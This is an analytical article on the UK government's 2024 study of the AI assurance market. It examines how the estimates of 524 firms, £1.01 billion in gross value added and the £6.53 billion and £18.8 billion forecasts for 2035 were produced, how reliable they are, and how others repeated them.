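# Assuring a Responsible Future for AI: the UK government's 2024 study of the AI assurance market

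## What is the report, and how was the research done?

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* is a study of the UK market for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems deserve trust. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 6 November 2024. The report includes estimates that 524 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, that they generate £1.01 billion of gross value added, and that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. DSIT also concluded that demand and supply were both below their potential, and listed the steps it planned to take in response. Most of the evidence came from outside contractors, whose papers DSIT published as annexes.

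### AI assurance, and two ways of measuring a market

DSIT defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. For example, a bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a loan might hire a testing firm to carry out a bias audit, which checks whether the model turns down women more often than their finances warrant. The testers examine the data that goes into the model and the decisions that come out. They measure approval rates for men and women, evaluate the gap against criteria agreed beforehand, and communicate their findings in a written conclusion that the bank can show to its board or regulator.

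The idea comes from accountancy. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from a government body called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), borrowed the accountants' list of what an assurance job needs: three parties (here the bank, the testers and whoever relies on their conclusion), a subject that someone can assess, suitable criteria, enough evidence, and a conclusion. In the lending case, the criteria are the hard part. The CDEI thought a universal standard of fairness very unlikely, and suggested that people might agree on how to measure bias while the acceptable amount depends on context. Two competent auditors could therefore measure the same gap and disagree about whether the model passes.

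A bias audit is one of several assurance techniques. An impact assessment considers the harms a system might cause, usually through questionnaires and judgement. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. The bank could test the model itself, rely on tests by the company that built it, or hire an outside firm. Assurance by an organisation that neither built nor uses the system is called third-party assurance, and much of DSIT's argument concerns the shortage of it.

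DSIT uses two measures for its money figures, turnover and gross value added (GVA). Turnover is a firm's total sales. GVA is the value of what a firm produces minus the goods and services it uses up in producing it. If the testing firm charges the bank £100,000 and pays another company £30,000 for specialist statistical work, its turnover is £100,000 and its GVA is £70,000, which covers its staff costs and profit. If the statistical company also counts as an assurance firm and buys nothing from other companies, the two firms' combined turnover is £130,000, although the bank spent only £100,000. Their combined GVA is £100,000, because GVA counts the statistical work only once.

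The £1.01 billion is gross value added. DSIT estimates the gap between the present market and possible demand by comparing spending with turnover, so a reader cannot simply add that gap to the £1.01 billion. The executive summary makes this easy to miss, because DSIT writes there that the firms are "generating an estimated £1.01 billion" and does not use the words "gross value added" until later.

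### Why the government wanted a market study

The reasons for promoting AI assurance go back to the CDEI's 2021 roadmap. The CDEI wanted assurance to support adoption by giving people evidence about which AI systems deserve their trust. Without that evidence, they may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or avoid one that does. The CDEI also saw a role for assurance in regulation, since rules achieve little if nobody can check whether companies follow them. This was especially important in Britain because the government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, each writing guidelines for its own sector.

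The third reason was commercial. The CDEI pointed out that the UK's cyber security industry had employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019. It also cited research for the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, in which the consultancy Frontier Economics and the data company glass.ai had found 890 firms, with 30,000 staff, that sold "data assurance", meaning services that build confidence in data. The CDEI concluded by analogy that AI assurance was likely to become a significant industry in its own right, although nobody had yet counted the AI assurance firms.

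The 2024 report repeats the cyber security comparison. In the foreword, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, values the UK's "assurance ecosystem for cyber security" at nearly £4 billion. This looks very much like the CDEI's number, but the CDEI gave it for the whole cyber security industry, which is much broader than assurance.

The CDEI set up an AI Assurance Programme to carry out the roadmap, and the programme spent its first year asking companies what barriers they faced. The CDEI's *Industry Temperature Check* (2022) drew on ministerial roundtables, a symposium, interviews and an online survey, and focused on recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. Participants complained of fragmented services, uncertain regulation and a lack of skills, which gave the 2024 research earlier findings to build on. The programme still had no estimate of the market's size.

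In February 2024, while the work was under way, the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024), or RTA, a directorate within DSIT, and it produced the report under that name. In January 2025, DSIT divided the RTA's work among other teams and moved AI assurance to a new AI Opportunities Unit, as the RTA announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

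### Four pieces of research

Frontier Economics produced the market figures, including the count of firms, the £1.01 billion and the 2035 projection. According to its paper, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, DSIT asked the firm to estimate the size of the market, explain the barriers to it, assess how far it might grow and identify policies that could help. Frontier also interviewed stakeholders, separately from the interviews described below, and identified the barriers partly by applying economic theory to what it knew about the market. Its work can indicate how much commercial activity there is, but not whether the services are any good, because a firm selling worthless audits would add to GVA just as a careful one does.

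The award notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, describes the study as part of a programme meant to develop "a globally leading UK AI assurance ecosystem". DSIT was therefore paying to measure a market it was already committed to enlarging. This is fairly common in industrial policy and does not make the estimates wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the assumptions behind them.

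The second strand was an online survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries, including manufacturing, retail, financial services and medicine. The consultancy DG Cities ran it with the polling company YouGov. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) describes its purpose as learning how people in industry understand the vocabulary of AI assurance. Respondents chose between terms such as "AI governance" and "AI assurance", said which techniques they had heard of, and gave their views on a possible tool for translating between terms. They also answered questions about AI risks and how comfortable they were demonstrating compliance with regulation.

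The estimates of 524 firms and £1.01 billion in value added come from the economic analysis, not the industry survey. The survey covered terminology, and its respondents were managers in industries that would mostly buy assurance, not sell it, so it gives no basis for estimating suppliers' value added. Readers often attribute the figures to the survey, which is understandable because DSIT lists the "large-scale industry survey" first among its evidence and the economic analysis last.

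The survey is reasonably large for its purpose. If the 1,347 respondents were a random sample, percentages for the whole group would have a margin of error of a little under three points either way. If they were split evenly among seven industries, the margin for each industry would be about seven points, so small differences between sectors mean little. It is hard to judge how close the sample was to random, because Houghton and King give neither a sampling method nor a response rate in the summary that DSIT published. They say they put the questions on risk and compliance to leaders already using AI, so those answers should not be taken to represent British business in general. Managers who recognise the name of a technique have also not necessarily paid for it.

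DG Cities also interviewed 30 business leaders who develop or deploy AI in recruitment and human resources, finance, and connected and autonomous vehicles. The CDEI had examined the same sectors in 2022, choosing them for the breadth of their risks, which include discrimination in hiring, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and danger to life on the roads. The interviews help explain the survey answers. A banker, for example, can say why "risk management" fits the way a bank already works and "assurance" does not. But 30 people across three sectors, or about ten in each if they were evenly spread, are too few to show how common a view is. DG Cities also recruited at least partly through a public appeal, in *How are UK banks defining AI assurance?*, for professionals working on AI in banking. People who answer such an appeal probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

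The last strand, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), covers 35 members of the public, whom the firm recruited for a mix of ages, ethnic and social backgrounds, and attitudes to technology. (DSIT's report misnames the firm as "Thinks Strategy and Consulting".) Each person attended two 90-minute online focus groups a week apart, with six groups in each round. The first round covered AI, trust and first impressions of assurance. In the second, the researchers tried out terms such as "safety testing" and "bias audit" on four uses of AI: self-driving cars, personalised health care, lesson planning and unlocking a phone by face recognition.

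This design suits the question of which words reassure people and why. It gives no percentages for the population, and DSIT sensibly quotes none. Thinks itself points out a subtler limit. None of the participants had heard of "AI assurance" before, and they asked for more detail only after long discussion, though they already used products such as Alexa without asking for any. What people want from assurance after three hours of talking about it may be rather different from what they look for when they buy something.

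### From contract to publication

Frontier won the £159,725 contract on 21 November 2023 after a small competition among approved suppliers. Work began on 29 November and the contract ended on 22 March 2024, so its economists had about sixteen weeks to define a young market, estimate its size, compare it with those in other countries and project it to 2035.

The focus group paper is dated March 2024, Frontier's assessment May, and the paper on the survey and interviews June. Imperial College London also cites Frontier's assessment under May, and lists Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz as its authors. The general election of July 2024 then replaced the Conservative government that had commissioned the research with a Labour one, and DSIT published everything together in November under its new ministers. DSIT's count of 524 firms "today" therefore describes the winter and spring of 2023–24.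 The gap of about half a year matters because DSIT itself argues that the industry is growing fast.

Kyle announced the report at the Financial Times Future of AI Summit. The RTA released two new products that day, the report itself and a public consultation, as the Scottish AI Alliance reported in its notice of the event. The other measures in the report were promises by DSIT to create an AI Assurance Platform, write a roadmap to trusted third-party assurance by the end of the year, work with the government's AI Safety Institute on new techniques, and build a tool explaining how the terminology of different countries fits together.

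The platform did not yet exist when the report was published. In the report, DSIT "is seeking to develop" it as a one-stop shop for guidance, tools and services. But the UK government's press release from the same day, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, stated that the platform "brings together guidance and new practical resources", as if businesses could already visit it. Some of the intended contents did exist, including a collection of example techniques and an introduction to AI assurance that the RTA had published earlier in the year. The press release also described the roadmap as a help in navigating international standards. According to the report, that is closer to the job of the terminology tool, and the roadmap was to be about building a market of independent assurance providers.

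The consultation opened immediately and covered AI Management Essentials, a draft self-assessment questionnaire that companies could use to check how well they manage the AI they build or use. DSIT had drawn the questions from existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It particularly wanted to hear from start-ups and smaller firms. The questionnaire covered an organisation's processes, not its AI products, so a bank could have completed it without testing its lending model. Comments closed on 29 January 2025. A year later, DSIT announced in its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* that it would not publish the tool.

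## What do the 524 firms and the £1.01 billion count?

The 524 firms are companies that Frontier Economics identified as suppliers of AI assurance in the UK. Only 84 specialise in it, and most of the others build AI systems or sell assurance as one of many services. Frontier estimates that assurance work across all 524 firms contributes £1.01 billion in gross value added, and that the firms employ 12,572 people. DSIT's main report contains very little about how Frontier arrived at these numbers, but readers can compare them with one another and with the government's other studies of AI companies.

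### How Frontier made the estimates

British companies register under a Standard Industrial Classification code, which lets statisticians add up the output of, say, every accountancy firm. AI has no such code, so the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* uses what it calls experimental methods to find AI companies. AI assurance has the same problem on a smaller scale, and researchers have to decide what counts as assurance and then search for firms that sell it.

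Frontier Economics (2021) had already done this for the "data assurance" market, starting from keywords. According to the ODI's *Data assurance market*, the researchers used software to scan the websites of more than two million UK businesses, and combined the results with news, social media, events and company filings. This approach can cover many firms quickly, but a website shows what a firm offers, with little indication of how much of it the firm sells.

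That was a separate study of a different market, so it does not show how the 2024 study was done. DSIT put the economic analysis in an annex, Frontier's *Economic assessment of the AI assurance market*, and gave only the results in the main report. The main report leaves out how Frontier searched for firms, what a firm had to offer to be listed, and whether anyone checked the list by hand. It also omits how Frontier separated assurance from the rest of a firm's business, and how it estimated value added and jobs for companies that publish neither.

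Separating AI assurance from a firm's other work matters most for the large consultancies. Frontier's summary describes the £1.01 billion as the contribution of "AI assurance activities", which implies that Frontier counted only part of what these firms do. The size of the total supports this, because all the work of even a few large consultancies would have brought it well above £1 billion.

### Who the 524 firms are

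DSIT divides the firms into four groups:

| Group | What the firms do | Number | Share of the 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Build AI systems and also supply assurance | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | Sell assurance among many other services | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised firms | Sell assurance as part of their core offering | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | Use AI and carry out assurance themselves | 33 | 6% |

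DSIT leaves out charities, universities and research organisations because they do not provide commercial services, yet it counts 33 in-house adopters that may not sell assurance either. A retailer that checks its own recommendation system sells assurance only if it also offers the checks to other companies, and DSIT does not say whether these firms do.

The same question applies to the 225 developers, where it has more effect on the totals. One company that builds recruitment software might sell its customers a separate tool for monitoring bias. Another might only test its own model before release, as competent software teams do, and charge nobody for it. Both do assurance in DSIT's sense, but only the first is a supplier in the assurance market. The main report gives no rule for telling them apart.

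Of the 524 firms, 407 are developers or diversified firms, and many suppliers of every kind sell advice or software but carry out no audits. The figure therefore covers more than auditors, though *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on the Global South, cites it as evidence of "a new industry of AI auditors". The same paper cites a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which only 37% of people who considered themselves practitioners of algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Companies' descriptions of themselves are probably not a much better guide to who carries out audits.

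The firms sell two kinds of products and services. The first is advice, training and help with procedures. For example, a bank might pay a consultant to decide who must approve a new lending model and what records to keep. The second is technical tools for assessing the system itself, such as software for running a bias audit. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which several UK regulators coordinate their work, divides services more finely into governance, empirical and technical. A governance audit would examine the bank's policies, an empirical audit the model's inputs and outputs, and a technical audit the code and data inside the model.

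DSIT, drawing on the DRCF's research, adds that larger providers tend to audit a system's whole life and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend to offer hands-off governance audits. Two firms counted equally may therefore sell very different amounts of scrutiny. DSIT says accreditation might become a third kind of product, but in 2024 the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

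DSIT places 47–69% of suppliers in London, 5–12% in the South East, 5–11% in Scotland and 2–12% in the North West. These ranges are surprisingly wide, since a company's location can usually be looked up. Sampling error doesn't explain them well, because even if the 524 firms were a random sample, the margin for London would be only about four points either way. Each range might run from the lowest to the highest figure among different types of firm. Or the low figures might count only head offices and the high ones any office, so that a consultancy with offices in London and Edinburgh would count in both places. DSIT gives neither explanation, but either would account for the upper ends adding up to 104%, which would be impossible if they all described the same firms with one location each.

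### The money and the workforce

The £1.01 billion is value added, so the firms' sales must be higher. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, treated the figure as "revenues" in *Where are we now with AI assurance*. Later documents also get the date slightly wrong. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and Karner, Knack and colleagues' *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026) both give £1.01 billion as the market's value "in 2024", but Frontier's contract ended in March 2024, too early for a full year of data.

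The £1.01 billion divided among 12,572 workers is about £80,000 each, which is believable for skilled technical and advisory work. The figures for specialised firms are harder to interpret. DSIT attributes £0.36 billion to them, so 16% of the firms produce 36% of the value. They average £4.3 million per firm, or roughly 53 staff at £80,000 each, yet DSIT describes them as "predominantly microbusinesses and SMEs".

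A microbusiness has fewer than ten employees, and an SME (a small or medium-sized enterprise) fewer than 250, so a firm with 53 staff is an SME and there is no outright contradiction. But a microbusiness with nine staff would add only about £0.7 million. If 60 of the 84 were microbusinesses of that size, the other 24 would each have to add about £13 million and employ around 165 people. This is possible, but it would mean that a couple of dozen firms earned nearly all the money and that the average is a poor guide to a typical specialist.

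A firm qualifies as specialised if assurance is "part of" its core offering, so it may have other substantial products. If Frontier counted everything such a firm does, the £0.36 billion includes work unrelated to assurance.

The staffing figures raise a similar doubt about developers. DSIT reports that specialised firms and developers account for 96% of the assurance workforce. That leaves about 500 people for the 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters, or a little over two each. Frontier evidently counted only a small share of these companies' employees. If the specialists employ about 4,500 people, as their value added suggests, the developers must employ around 7,600, an average of 34 each. These estimates are rough because value added per worker varies between firms.

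The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, published in 2023, estimated that the whole AI sector had 3,170 companies and 50,040 jobs in 2022, or about 16 AI workers per company. So the average developer on Frontier's list would have twice as many people working on assurance as the average AI company had working on AI of any kind. A few very large developers could be pulling the average up. Frontier may also have counted a much larger share of the developers' workforce than of the consultancies', though the main report gives no way to confirm this.

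Later editions of the sector study are closer to Frontier's date. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports 86,139 AI-related jobs in 2024, up 21,600 in a year, which implies about 64,500 in 2023. Frontier's 12,572 assurance workers would be about a fifth of that. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* gives the sector's value added as £5.8 billion, and £1.01 billion would be 17% of that.

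The two groups of workers do not overlap completely. A lawyer who advises on AI risk at a consultancy might be part of the assurance workforce but not the AI sector. But since 96% of the assurance workers are at developers and specialised firms, the overlap should be large. One in five AI workers is a lot for an industry that DSIT describes as "nascent", with customers who often don't understand what it sells.

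The figures probably reflect a broad definition of assurance. Such a definition is defensible because engineers spend much of their time testing, and testing helps show whether a system deserves trust. But it makes the £1.01 billion a poor measure of what customers spend. Much of that total may represent work that developers do on their own products, which a bank looking for an independent tester could not buy.

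### From 17 specialists to 84

DSIT singles out the 84 specialised firms as its most significant finding on the market's size. Their number is nearly five times the "just 17" that DSIT cites from the government's first AI sector study, and DSIT concludes that this part of the market "has grown significantly in the space of two years".

The comparison does not establish growth, because the two studies had different purposes. The UK government's first study, by Perspective Economics, glass.ai, Ipsos and a group of academics, profiled the whole AI sector, of which assurance was a small part. Frontier looked specifically for assurance suppliers. A consultancy that audits other companies' models but builds no AI of its own could easily appear in Frontier's list but not in the earlier one. DSIT does not show that the two studies defined a specialist in the same way, and it did not apply Frontier's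 definition to the earlier year.

Some of the increase is surely real, given the growth in interest in AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the average of £4.3 million in value added is a reason to doubt that most of it is. If the rise were all growth, at least 67 of the 84 firms would have entered the business within about two years. New firms are usually small, so a group made up largely of newcomers would be unlikely to average around 50 staff. More likely, many of them were already trading in 2022 and the first study missed them or put them in another category. DSIT doesn't give the firms' founding dates, which are public at Companies House and would settle much of this, although an older firm may also have moved into assurance recently.

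In the same month that it published the assurance report, DSIT commissioned Perspective Economics to study companies that protect software and AI from attack. The resulting *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) gives a third count, of 14 specialists in cyber security for AI. Security is only one of the things that an assurance firm might examine, so 14 and 84 can both be right. Because the studies differ in scope, the drop from 17 to 14 is not evidence that the industry shrank, and the rise from 17 to 84 calls for the same caution.

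### 524 firms or 161?

The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two different counts of the firms in the market. The ministerial foreword has "over 524 companies", which turns an estimate of 524 into a minimum. According to the introduction, DSIT's November 2024 analysis "identified an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The roadmap does not explain the difference, and 161 does not appear in DSIT's main report.

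No combination of the four groups adds up to 161, so that figure must cut across them or come from a separate count. The words "UK-based" suggest that 524 firms may supply assurance in the UK and 161 of them are based there, including the 84 specialists, which DSIT also calls UK-based. On that reading, 363 of the suppliers, or 69%, would be foreign companies selling into Britain.

The first reading seems better than the alternative, that the 161 are the third-party firms, though neither document confirms it. The alternative would suit the roadmap's subject, which is third-party assurance, and 161 out of 524 would match the foreword's description of third-party firms as "a relatively small portion" of the market. But the specialised and diversified firms together number 266, and most of them presumably work for outside customers. If the first reading is correct, anyone who cites 524 as the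 number of British AI assurance companies is overstating it more than threefold.

### The comparison with other countries

DSIT states that the UK's AI assurance market is bigger, relative to economic activity, than those of the US, Germany and France. A footnote in the PDF edition defines economic activity as total GDP in 2023, so DSIT was dividing some measure of each market by the country's GDP. UK GDP was roughly £2.7 trillion that year, and £1.01 billion is about 37p in every £1,000 of it. The US economy is around eight times as large, so a US market worth £7 billion would be smaller than the UK's relative to GDP, despite being about seven times its size.

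The main report contains no figures for the other three countries, and DSIT does not make clear whether the ranking uses value added, jobs or numbers of firms. The result depends heavily on how Frontier counted firms abroad. If it searched less thoroughly for them in its sixteen weeks, it would have found fewer, and that alone could have put Britain first.

Language could produce the same effect. DSIT later notes that the British government uses the term "AI assurance", while the main American framework uses "AI risk management". A search for the British term would miss American companies that do the same work under the other name, and German and French companies that describe it in their own languages. Frontier may have allowed for this, but the main report does not say so.

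An American firm with a London office might count towards the British market, the American one or both. If most of the 524 firms are foreign, that choice could also decide the ranking. The UK government nevertheless repeated the ranking in the 2025 roadmap, again without figures for the other countries.

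## Where did the 2035 forecast come from, and how were the figures received?

The £6.53 billion forecast extends Frontier's £1.01 billion estimate to 2035 at roughly the growth rate of the previous five years, so every doubt about the estimate also applies to the forecast. In September 2025, ten months after the report, DSIT gave a new 2035 figure of £18.8 billion, which uses the same starting point but a much faster growth rate. Little criticism of either forecast seems to have been published, and most organisations that wrote about them just repeated them.

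### The growth rate behind £6.53 billion

To go from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035, the market would have to multiply by about 6.47 in eleven years, growing by about 18.5% a year. DSIT does not state this rate in its main report. If the growth is counted from 2023, which arguably fits the dates of Frontier's work better, the rate is 16.8%.

Because growth compounds, small changes in the rate have large effects. One percentage point either way moves the 2035 figure by about £0.6 billion, and bigger changes produce very different markets:

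| Annual growth from £1.01 billion in 2024 | Value added in 2035 |
|---|---|
| 10% | £2.9 billion |
| 15% | £4.7 billion |
| 18.5% (the 2024 forecast) | £6.5 billion |
| 25% | £11.8 billion |
| Just over 30% (the 2025 forecast) | £18.8 billion |

The past growth rate is uncertain. Growth of 18.5% a year for five years implies that the market was worth about £0.43 billion in 2019. Nobody had counted AI assurance firms at that time, so Frontier must have reconstructed the earlier figure or taken a growth rate from something else, such as company accounts or a related market. DSIT doesn't say which. If the market was actually worth £0.5 billion in 2019, £70 million more than implied, the growth rate falls to about 15% and the 2035 forecast falls by £1.8 billion to £4.7 billion. Frontier could easily have underestimated the 2019 figure. If it added up the old accounts of firms that were still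 trading in 2024, it would have missed the firms that had closed and so overstated growth.

DSIT also does not say whether the figures allow for inflation. The five years included the high inflation of 2022 and 2023, so a growth rate in cash terms would project some of that inflation forward to 2035. If the £6.53 billion forecast is in 2035 prices and inflation averages 2%, it would be worth about £5.3 billion in 2024 prices.

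As further evidence of growth, DSIT reports that 80% of specialised UK firms show "growth signals". The main report doesn't define these signals, and the figure gives the share of specialists that are growing, not how fast they are growing.

Using a constant growth rate also means assuming that the market will not slow as it gets larger. In the final year, it would have to add about £1 billion, as much as its entire value in 2024. Many young industries grow quickly from a small base and then slow once the keenest customers have bought.

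But the forecast could also be too low. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning demand for it follows the use of AI. According to the UK government's latest AI sector study, the sector's value added rose from £3.7 billion in 2022 to £5.8 billion in 2023 and £11.8 billion in 2024. If assurance had kept its share of the sector, it would have been worth about £2 billion by 2024, twice Frontier's estimate. The number of AI companies in the study rose by 58% in the last year, so some of the sector's growth may be due to better detection, but probably not all of it.

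### Would the market get there without new policies?

Kyle writes in the report's foreword that the market "could move beyond £6.53 billion by 2035 if action is taken", and the executive summary includes a similar condition. But later in the report, DSIT says that the market could reach £6.53 billion "even if many current market barriers continue to exist". Frontier Economics says the same in its own summary and presents its policy proposals as ways to achieve a higher growth rate, so on its account £6.53 billion is roughly what the market would reach if things go on as they are.

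The two statements are compatible if "beyond" in the foreword means that the market will reach £6.53 billion without action and grow larger with it. But DSIT doesn't estimate how much larger, and most readers of the foreword will take £6.53 billion to be the result of action.

The difference matters for judging policy. Suppose the market would reach £6.53 billion with no new measures and £7 billion with them. The measures would be worth £0.47 billion a year by 2035. A reader of the foreword who credited them with all the growth up to £6.53 billion would value them at £5.52 billion, nearly twelve times too much. On Frontier's reading, the forecast cannot be used to estimate what the AI Assurance Platform or any other measure in the report would add. Even the trend includes some effect of policy, because the government had been promoting AI assurance since 2021 and presumably would have to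 continue.

The UK government's press release dropped the condition. It described the market as "set to grow six-fold", and its title promised to "unlock £6.5 billion over next decade". About £1 billion of that already existed. The title could also be read as giving a total for the decade, but £6.53 billion is the forecast for 2035 alone. At 18.5% annual growth, the total from 2025 to 2035 would be about £35 billion.

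### The gap between sales and possible demand

As further evidence of the market's potential, DSIT estimates that current turnover is between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion below what customers might spend. The top of this range is nearly five times the bottom, and the main report does not explain how Frontier arrived at either figure. In its summary, Frontier attributes the finding that supply lags behind possible demand to the stakeholders it interviewed. Interviews can support the claim that a gap exists, but they are a weak basis for measuring it, especially if many of the people interviewed sell assurance.

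The gap is also hypothetical. Any money customers spend is a supplier's turnover, so the missing billions must be purchases that nobody is making yet. Some might come from customers who want a service but can't find a supplier. Others would come from companies that, in DSIT's view, do not yet understand why they need assurance and would need persuading first.

The gap is measured in turnover, so adding its upper end to the £1.01 billion of value added gives a meaningless total, though the result, £6.06 billion, happens to be close to the forecast. Turnover and value added can differ widely. In the UK government's first AI sector study, AI companies earned £10.6 billion in revenue in 2022 and produced £3.7 billion of value added, or 35p for every pound of revenue. Large companies produced 60p, and small and medium-sized ones much less. By 2024 the sector average was 49p.

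If assurance firms resemble AI companies in general, their £1.01 billion of value added implies a turnover of roughly £2 billion to £2.9 billion. Closing the gap completely would then add £0.4 billion to £2.5 billion of value added. Even the higher figure would bring the market to about £3.5 billion, a little over half of the £6.53 billion forecast for 2035. Most of the rest would have to come from wider use of AI.

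### From £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion

In the 2025 roadmap, the UK government said the market could reach "over £18.8 billion GVA by 2035" if the country addresses barriers to widespread AI adoption. The roadmap gives the same £1.01 billion for 2024, so the market would have to grow by just over 30% a year to reach that. It gives no method or source for the new figure and does not mention the old one.

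Feryal Clark, the minister who signed the roadmap's foreword, announced it to Parliament in a written statement on the same day. Clark (2025) put the possible value at "as much as £18.8 billion", although the roadmap gives that figure as a minimum.

It is unclear whether £18.8 billion is a second scenario from Frontier or a new estimate. Several things suggest it came from Frontier. The starting value and the number of firms are unchanged, the roadmap lists only one economic analysis among its sources, and Frontier had already written of a "higher growth rate" with the right policies. But DSIT did not use the figure in November 2024, even though it was looking for evidence of the market's potential.

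The briefing on defence and security by Karner and colleagues cites page 4 of Frontier's assessment for the £1.01 billion but cites the roadmap for the £18.8 billion. This is weak evidence that the larger figure is not in Frontier's assessment, since they could otherwise have cited it from there. Whether or not it is, DSIT reports no new measurement of the market, so the near-tripling of the forecast comes from a different assumption about growth.

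The condition attached to the forecast also changed. In 2024, DSIT wrote about barriers within the assurance market, such as the shortage of ways to judge the quality of a service. The £18.8 billion figure depends on removing barriers to AI adoption in general. These could include computing costs, poor data or a lack of skilled staff, which better assurance would do little to fix. The roadmap's measures mostly concern assurance, so they could all succeed without meeting the condition.

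The new figure of £18.8 billion is ambitious, as a rough estimate of jobs shows. At the 2024 level of value added per worker, a market that size would employ about 234,000 people, compared with about 81,000 for £6.53 billion. The whole British AI sector had 86,139 workers in 2024. Inflation and higher productivity would lower both job estimates, and the AI sector will probably be much larger by 2035, but an assurance workforce nearly three times the size of the 2024 AI sector would still be remarkable.

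### Comparisons with other markets

DSIT supports its case for growth with figures from related markets, including "nearly £4 billion" for cyber security. In the CDEI's original, that figure covers the whole industry, not only assurance. This makes the forecasts look bolder, because AI assurance would be over 60% larger at £6.53 billion than all of British cyber security was in 2019, and nearly five times as large at £18.8 billion.

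DSIT also reports a prediction that the UK's AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035. It credits the "US International Trade Organisation", apparently meaning the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises American exporters. The prediction appears in the agency's *United Kingdom Artificial Intelligence Market 2023*, a short guide that values the market at $21 billion and gives no source or method for either figure.

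A trillion dollars is about £780 billion, more than thirty times the AI sector's revenue in 2024. It is also over five times the $184 billion that DSIT quotes in the same passage for the global AI industry in 2024.

The number probably began as an estimate of how much AI would add to the UK economy, which is different from the size of the AI market. On another page, *United Kingdom Artificial Intelligence Market*, the agency says that AI will "add $1 trillion to the UK economy by 2035", and what looks like an older International Trade Administration page gives $880 billion. If a supermarket buys forecasting software for £1 million and saves £10 million in wasted food, AI sellers earn £1 million, but the economy gains much more. Assurance firms sell to people who build or use AI, so their prospects depend more directly on spending on AI than on its total benefit. The trillion-dollar figure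 is therefore poor evidence for any forecast of the assurance market.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) had published another forecast four months before the report, in *Assuring growth*, a briefing co-published by the Social Market Foundation think tank. They put the world market for "AI assurance technologies" at $276 billion by 2030. The figure came from modelling by the investment firm Juniper Ventures, which started from a market of $1.6 billion in 2023, so the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. They supposed that Britain might win 8.5% of it, the same as its share of the global cyber security market in 2022, which would give British companies about £18 billion in annual revenue by 2030. They acknowledged that the return was difficult to predict.

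The similarity between the £18 billion and DSIT's £18.8 billion is a coincidence. The first is revenue in 2030, the second is value added in 2035, and they cover different markets. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways include tamper-proof enclosures for computer chips, watermarks for AI-generated images, and research into making AI systems pursue their developers' goals. Few of these would count as assurance services in Frontier's sense, and the briefing says that many of the technologies do not yet exist or are at an early stage.

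The starting points are also hard to reconcile. Juniper's global figure of $1.6 billion (about £1.3 billion) is less than the turnover that Frontier's estimate implies for Britain alone. A wider definition should give a larger market. The most likely explanation is that Frontier counted a great deal of consultancy and developers' own testing, while Juniper counted sales of specialised technology.

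More recent evidence makes the $276 billion look far too high. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects the world market for securing AI systems to reach $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. Security is one of the five areas in the *Assuring growth* definition. If the security market kept growing at the same 60% a year, it would be worth about $20 billion in 2030, leaving more than $250 billion for the other four areas. Gartner may define security more narrowly, but hardly narrowly enough to explain so large a gap. Its forecast does show that growth of 30% a year is plausible for such a market, at least for a few years.

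### How others used the figures

Most of the early coverage, like the foreword, treated the £6.53 billion as conditional on government action. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, said in *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024) that the market could grow six-fold "if market barriers are addressed". *UK Government Report Highlights Opportunities in AI Assurance*, from IST, a professional body for technical staff, gave almost the same condition. Martin Cooper's *What is AI assurance?*, written for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, went further, saying that the projection "assumes action to scale demand and supply", although Frontier had assumed only that growth would continue at a similar rate.

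Law firms mainly summarised the report for clients. Pinsent Masons wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "with appropriate support", while Burges Salmon quoted DSIT's main findings at length. The patent firm Boult Wade Tennant, in *UK's AI Assurance Platform* (2024), described a market "projected to grow to £6bn by 2035", leaving out the report's "could" and stating no condition.

The £18.8 billion figure spread in much the same way. Burges Salmon attributed it to DSIT and widened the condition to cover obstacles to assurance as well as obstacles to AI adoption. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) gave it as "nearly £19 billion" if "the right conditions are created", a condition too vague to test. Karner and colleagues cited the $276 billion, £1.01 billion and £18.8 billion figures in two consecutive sentences without mentioning that the $276 billion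 covers a different set of products.

Few people challenged the numbers, which isn't very surprising. techUK's members include assurance companies; accountants and IT professionals hope to do the work; and law firms can advise on it. All of them benefit if clients and ministers believe the market will be large. Most of these writers also used the figures as background and were more interested in the government's plans.

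The closest thing to a challenge to the figures came in the same ICAEW article that mistook the £1.01 billion for revenue. It quotes Tim Gordon, a co-founder of the consultancy Best Practice AI, who thought there were probably "more assurers trying to work out what they should be doing" than assurers doing it. Gordon added that companies could still get insurance without having their AI assured, so they lacked one obvious commercial reason to pay for assurance. He was giving his impression of the market and did not dispute DSIT's estimate. But if his impression was right in March 2025, rather little of the £1.01 billion can have come from independent checking of AI systems.

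## What does the report say holds the market back, and has anything changed?

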